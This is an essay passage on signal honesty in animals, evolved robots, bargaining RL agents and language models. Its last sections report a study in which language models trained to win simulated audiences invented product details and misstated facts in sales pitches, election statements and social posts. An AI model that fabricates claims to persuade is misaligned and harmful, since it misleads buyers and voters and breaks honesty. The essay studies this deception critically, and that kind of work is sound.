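In the first, researchers played a rival's song on a male song sparrow's territory and recorded his behaviour for five minutes. They then revealed a stuffed sparrow above the loudspeaker and gave him 14 minutes to attack it. Twenty of the 95 males attacked. The researchers compared six displays, including how often the birds sang, switched songs and waved their wings. The only difference in the minute before an attack was that attackers sang more soft songs than non-attackers. These songs can be 36 decibels quieter than a sparrow's loudest normal songs.

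Experiments with swamp sparrows and black-throated blue warblers had similar results. The table compares how often the best combination of displays predicted a bird's behaviour with how often a researcher would have been right by always guessing that it wouldn't attack:

| Species | Males that attacked | Correct predictions from displays | Correct if always guessing "no attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
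| Song sparrow | 20 of 95 | 74% | 79% |
| Swamp sparrow | 9 of 40 | 85% | 78% |
| Black-throated blue warbler | 19 of 54 | 93% | 65% |

The song sparrow figure is less impressive than it sounds, although the difference in soft singing between attackers and non-attackers was far too large to be likely by chance. The warblers provide the best evidence that a threat can accurately predict an attack.

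Most of the other displays did not predict an attack. One explanation is that they once did, until bluffers made them unreliable. Another is that they signal something short of an attack. For example, a song sparrow that answers a rival with the rival's own song may be taking an early step in an escalation that leads to soft song and then to fighting.

Other evidence suggests that some individuals regularly threaten too much or too little. Számadó cites work by Akçay and colleagues, who found that aggressive animals tended to underuse threat displays while less aggressive ones overused them. Threats can therefore be informative on average and still mislead receivers about particular rivals. The link between song and aggression also depends on what researchers measure. *Personality predicts song complexity in superb fairy-wrens*, a 2025 study, found that more aggressive birds sang songs with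 fewer syllables, but this finding is about lasting differences between birds rather than whether a bird is about to attack.

The effort of singing probably doesn't keep soft song honest, since singing quietly is unlikely to take more effort than singing loudly. Receivers might keep it honest by attacking birds that threaten without intending to attack. But these experiments used stuffed birds, which can't retaliate, so they show what attackers do but not what happens to bluffers. Nor has anyone shown that soft song makes rival songbirds retreat, although quiet calls seem to have that effect on some corn crakes.

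Male cuttlefish are a harder case for the idea that receivers enforce honesty. Rivals display bold stripes at each other, and the darkness of a male's face shows how ready he is to escalate. In contests that ended without a fight, the male that withdrew always had the paler face. When both faces stayed dark, the males usually pushed each other, and sometimes grappled and bit.

A male reluctant to fight could apparently darken his face and withdraw before the grappling began, with little penalty. Shelley Adamo and Roger Hanlon, who studied these contests, suggested that an unwilling male still displays stripes to identify himself as male, and pales his face to show that he won't escalate. This explains why he gives both signals at once, but not why he doesn't try a dark face first. If bluffing really is that safe, Enquist's condition can't explain why cuttlefish are honest.

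## Deception and concealment in evolved robots and trained AI agents

Researchers can rerun the evolution of robots under new conditions to find out what keeps signals honest, which they can't do with cuttlefish. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved robots that searched for food in groups and could light up. They varied how closely the robots in a group were related, and whether selection acted on single robots or on whole groups.

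### Ten robots and room for eight

Ten robots started each trial at random points in a square arena three metres wide. A food source stood near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, which a robot could see from anywhere in the arena. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper beneath them, which was grey at the food and black at the poison. A trial lasted one minute, or 1,200 time steps. A robot gained a point for each step it spent at the food and lost a point for each step at the poison.

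Each robot also had a ring that could emit blue light. The light initially had no meaning, and producing it carried no direct penalty. But only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its own place.

A simple neural network controlled each robot. Two of its ten inputs registered recent contact with food or poison, and the other eight measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Its three outputs set the speed of the two tracks and switched the blue ring on or off. Each robot inherited the strengths of the 30 connections between inputs and outputs. These strengths could lead it to approach, avoid or ignore blue light. De Bourcier and Wheeler's receivers, by contrast, could never evolve to approach in response to a threat.

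Floreano and colleagues bred 100 groups of ten robots in a physics simulation for 500 generations, starting from random genomes. They then loaded evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved in the same way. The robots in each group were either clones or unrelated. Under individual selection, the 200 highest-scoring robots became the parents of the next generation, while under group selection, all the robots in the 20 best groups did. The researchers ran each of the four combinations of relatedness and selection 20 times, and repeated them with the blue lights switched off.

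In three of the four combinations, groups with working lights scored 7–17% more than groups without them. Clones under group selection evolved two signalling systems. In 12 runs they lit up mainly near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Lighting up near the food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197, yet none of these populations switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have done worse, because the two had to match.

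Unrelated robots under individual selection were the exception, scoring 4.7% less with working lights than without, according to Mitri. They tended to light up away from the food, but robots approached blue light in 17 of the 20 runs. Floreano and colleagues called this deception.

### Hiding the food

Two years later, the same laboratory revised that interpretation. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, began by forcing unrelated robots to light up at random half of the time. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, their blue light became most concentrated around it. The light was now a cue, meaning it gave information without having evolved to do so. Within ten generations, robots had evolved to approach the light.

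Mitri and colleagues then let the use of the light evolve as well. The information score described earlier, which runs from 0 to 1, rose to 0.12 by generation 16 as robots crowded around the food, then fell steeply over the next 30 generations. Robots were lighting up less often, and the drop was greatest at the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there.

The robots flashed everywhere at first, then mostly stopped flashing near the food, where the light revealed its location. The light far from the food therefore looks less like a lure than it did in 2007. Mitri concluded that the robots were concealing information rather than deceiving one another.

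But if robots were hiding the food, it is strange that others went on approaching the light. Mitri and colleagues explain this by the way selection on senders and receivers interacts:

1. When the light is a good guide to the food, receivers evolve to approach it.
2. A robot that lights up at the food then attracts rivals, so selection favours robots that stay dark there.
3. As more of them stay dark, the light becomes a poorer guide and receivers respond to it less.
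4. A robot that does light up at the food now attracts few rivals and loses little, so selection against it weakens.

Mutation keeps producing robots that light up at the food, and selection eventually becomes too weak to remove them all. Blue light therefore still provides some information about where the food is, and robots remain slightly attracted to it. On a scale from −1 (always avoiding blue light) to 1 (always approaching it), the average response settled at about 0.06, compared with 0.2 when robots had to flash at random.

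To test the role of mutation, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold halfway through a run. Robots then lit up at the food a third less often, as the explanation predicts. But the information score and the attraction hardly changed. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them were at the food, which made up for each one lighting up less often.

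The robots also varied widely around the average. Even late in the runs, 11.2% of them lit up more than half the time they were at the food, and about a third avoided blue light instead of approaching it. Selection evidently did little to reduce this variation. Robots with a response to the light of 0.09 had the highest average score, 0.29 points per time step, but those between −0.29 and 0.37 did about as well. A robot that ignored the light fell within that range, so approaching it can't have helped much.

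This makes it harder to explain why working lights lowered the scores of unrelated robots by 4.7%. Mitri blamed the 2.3% of robots with more extreme responses, whose scores averaged only 0.01, but they seem too few to account for the loss. Even if every other robot had averaged 0.29, these outliers would have lowered the overall average by only about 2%.

Whether the receivers were worse off depends on what they are compared with. Groups with lights did worse than groups without them, which meets Mitri's own test for deception. But a single robot in a group with lights would have gained nothing by ignoring them.

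### Signalling to relatives

Clones evolved useful signals even when selection acted on individuals, because a robot that led its groupmates to food was helping copies of its own genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had put this reasoning into a rule in 1964. Selection favours helping when

r·b > c

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the others gain and r is how closely they are related. If lighting up at the food loses a robot 3 points and brings its groupmates 10, it pays when r is above 0.3.

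Mitri tested intermediate levels of relatedness in groups of eight robots that were selected as individuals. Each group was a different mixture of clones, and its relatedness was the proportion of pairs that were genetically identical. A group of six clones and two other robots has 28 pairs, of which 15 are identical, so its relatedness is 0.54. The other groups had values of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.

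Signals were more reliable in more closely related groups (a rank correlation of 0.59), and those groups also scored higher (0.76). In a control experiment with robots that couldn't see blue light, relatedness didn't significantly affect scores, so the benefit must have come from the signals. Closely related robots lit up more at the food and less at the poison, but the total amount of flashing didn't differ significantly between the five levels of relatedness. A field biologist who judged honesty by how often animals signal, as many studies do, would have missed the effect.

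De Bourcier and Wheeler's animats also lived mostly among non-relatives and survived or died as individuals. This resembles the only combination of conditions in which the robots' lights did more harm than good.

### Learning to bargain

The robots' behaviour changed only between generations, whereas a reinforcement learning agent changes during its own lifetime, because training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Researchers have used this method to see whether agents with conflicting interests will invent a language.

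Messages in these experiments are usually "cheap talk". According to the review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), sending such messages doesn't reduce the sender's reward or commit the sender to anything. The receiver can't verify them either, so agents are free to lie.

In *Emergent communication through negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent privately valued each type of item at 0 to 10 per item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reached the turn limit without agreeing, both got nothing. The limit varied at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a known limit one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that its partner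 had to accept.

Cao and colleagues set the degree of shared interest through the reward. An agent received

R = α·(its own winnings) + β·(its partner's winnings)

where α was always 1. For selfish agents β was 0, and for "prosocial" agents it was 1. The agents could show each other their proposals, which were binding, or send strings of symbols that had no set meaning. In some versions they could do both or neither. If the proposals were hidden, an agent had to accept or refuse an offer it couldn't see, guided at most by the symbols.

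The table gives the pair's combined winnings as a share of the most they could have won:

| Agents | Proposals visible | Symbols only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 87% | 75% | 87% | 77% |
| Prosocial | 93% | 99% | 92% | 95% |

Selfish agents did no better with symbols than without them. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, whatever items were in the pool. The researchers also trained a classifier to infer each agent's private values from the messages. For selfish pairs, its accuracy was 21% for one agent and 25% for the other, compared with 20% for guessing. For prosocial pairs, in which one agent had become the speaker and the other the listener, accuracy was 81% for the agent that moved second but only 26% for the one that moved first.

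The selfish agents' symbols weren't deceptive, because a message that was always the same couldn't mislead anyone. The symbols never had any meaning, unlike the free threats in Maynard Smith's argument, which started out honest and became meaningless. As with Bullock's random starts, the result doesn't show what selfish agents would do with a language that already worked.

Cao and colleagues suspected that the agents might have learned to talk if they had met repeatedly and could punish a partner whose messages didn't match its proposals. But recognising a partner can also help an agent exploit it. In another experiment, they trained a selfish agent with a community of ten partners, only one of which was prosocial. When the agents could see each other's proposals and the selfish agent moved first, it won 81% of its maximum against the prosocial partner, and 96% when partners also carried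 identifying tags.

### How much conflict can communication survive?

Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues tested degrees of conflict between full cooperation and full competition, and argued that agents can also learn to communicate when their interests partly conflict.

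In the game, the sender knows the position of its target on a circle. The receiver sees only the sender's message and chooses a point. The sender wants that point to be close to its target, but the receiver's target is a fixed angle away, and the larger the angle, the less interest they share.

Suppose that each player loses one unit for every degree between the chosen point and its own target. A receiver that learns nothing from the message can only guess, and a random guess misses each target by 90 degrees on average. The players therefore lose 180 between them. If their targets are b degrees apart, no choice of point can bring the combined loss below b, so the most that communication can save them is 180 − b:

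| Angle between targets | Most the pair can save | Sender's loss if the receiver learns the truth and pleases itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180 | 0 |
| 60° | 120 | 60 |
| 120° | 60 | 120 |
| 180° | 0 | 180 |

At 60 degrees, the sender gains by telling the truth even to a selfish receiver, because it loses 60 instead of 90. At 120 degrees, it would do better to send no useful information. Both players would still benefit from a point halfway between the targets, where each would lose 60, but a receiver that knew the truth would have no reason to choose it.

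Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more, and that ordinary learning methods could produce communication between partly competing agents. They judged success against how the agents would have done without messages. They also distinguished communication from manipulation, in which one agent gains at the other's expense. A researcher who looked only at the sender's results could easily confuse the two.

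The distinction requires evidence about receivers as well as messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents whose messages revealed their next actions but did not affect any other agent. A classifier like Cao's would find information in such messages even though no other agent used it.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game and hid only one agent's proposals. This time, selfish agents learned to communicate. The earlier failure therefore seems to have come partly from the game's design, which gave the two agents too little to gain from talking. Communication had to benefit both agents, but they did not have to cooperate fully, which is close to what Noble had found in his signalling simulations.

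*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) reports that agents developed a better language when their team competed with another. The experiment doesn't bear on deception, because the agents that talked to each other were on the same side and had no reason to mislead. Noukhovitch and colleagues disputed that the setup involved real competition.

### Language models that compete for an audience

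Cao's agents had to invent a meaning for every symbol. A language model starts with words its audience already understands, so a researcher can check its claims against the facts without first working out what its signals mean. The model can also exploit an established language, which the selfish negotiators lacked.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

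A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 imaginary people, each with a short biography. Each person read two competing messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose between the messages. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the messages in one of two ways. The simpler method trained it to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, which they called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts.

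They measured success by having each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, where a 50% win rate would mean the two were evenly matched. To measure dishonesty, they had GPT-4o compare each message with its source and flag messages that misrepresented the source. People checked 100 of these judgements, covering misleading claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and agreed with 88.

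El and Zou also repeated the experiments with a second audience, defined by demographic details such as age and income instead of biographies. The table shows the results for text feedback. The last column is for the second audience and the others are for the first:

| Setting and model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
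|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% | +77% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% | −3% |

Some of the invented details were small. The description of a watch case did not say what the case was made of, but after text feedback a model advertised its "soft and flexible silicone material". A post about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78.

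The trade-off is less clear-cut than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods, and the election figures it pairs come from different models.

The relative changes can also be misleading because false claims were rare to begin with. Qwen's 40% rise in misleading sales pitches was an increase from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13, which could easily be chance, and it came with almost no increase in how often the pitches won. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number of misleading posts rose from 17 to 49, and it also rose sharply with the second audience. The best evidence for sales comes from Llama, whose misleading pitches rose from about 25 to 37 with the second audience while its win rate reached 57%.

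By contrast, Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading with the first audience, so success didn't always require more falsehood. With the second audience, their accuracy hardly changed.

It is also unclear how much of the change was due to the audience's preferences, because further training of any kind can alter how accurately a model writes. El and Zou could have separated the two effects by training another copy of each model on messages picked at random, but their main comparisons don't include such a copy.

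The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. But they were choosing between descriptions and did not have to use the products, so none of them experienced the consequences of a false claim, such as finding that a watch case was not silicone.

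### Could the receivers change their response?

None of these researchers compared their agents with de Bourcier and Wheeler's animats. The systems also differ in many ways, so any pattern across them is an interpretation and not an experimental result. One difference matters especially for whether misleading signals can last:

| Senders and receivers | What receivers could change | What happened |
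|---|---|---|
| Animats, first experiment | Nothing | Extreme bluffing when threats used little energy |
| Animats, second experiment | How strongly they retreated from threats | Receivers magnified the bluffs |
| Unrelated robots, selected as individuals | Whether they approached or avoided light, and how strongly | Senders hid the food, and receivers stayed weakly attracted to light |
| Selfish negotiators, symbols only | Their whole way of playing | The symbols carried almost no information |
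| Language models and simulated audiences | Nothing | Misleading claims became more common in most cases |

The language models' situation is closest to the first Sussex experiment. El and Zou trained only the writers and kept the audience model fixed, so a claim that worked at the start of training would work just as well at the end, however often it was false. The simulated customers couldn't see the product description, and choosing a misrepresented product did them no harm. The writers incurred no penalty for producing a false claim, and the audience imposed none. By the same marginal argument that applied to the animats, exaggeration should grow as long as it wins over more of the audience.

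The animats' movement rule rewarded every increase in a threat, true or false. A simulated reader of Llama's social media posts has more complicated preferences, and may favor an accurate post because it is clearer or more detailed. If receivers can't adapt, they won't learn to distrust a sender that lies, but whether lying benefits the sender still depends on what those receivers prefer.

An animat threatens the rival it is competing with, whereas El and Zou's writers competed with each other but addressed a third party, like males displaying to a female. The writers never read each other's messages, so the experiment doesn't test whether competing language models would learn to mislead each other.

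Among the receivers that could adapt, the robots and the negotiators were hard to exploit for long. The robots responded less to light as it became less informative, and the negotiators never came to rely on the symbols. Receivers in the second Sussex experiment could also adapt, but they continued to heed bluffs, probably because caution kept them out of fights. A robot that ignored blue light risked much less, since it could still find the food by its red glow.

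An experiment could test this with language models by also training the audience of simulated customers. After each round, the customers would find out what they had really bought, and training would make them less likely to repeat a bad choice. El and Zou suggest that real users might discourage fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge.

El and Zou also expect AI systems to do more of people's shopping, and argue that training sellers on simulated customers would then closely match real conditions. This is true only as long as the buying systems stay the same. If their developers retrained them after bad purchases, the buyers might learn to discount every seller's claims, including the honest ones, or to check a pitch against the manufacturer's specifications, which El and Zou's audience could not do.
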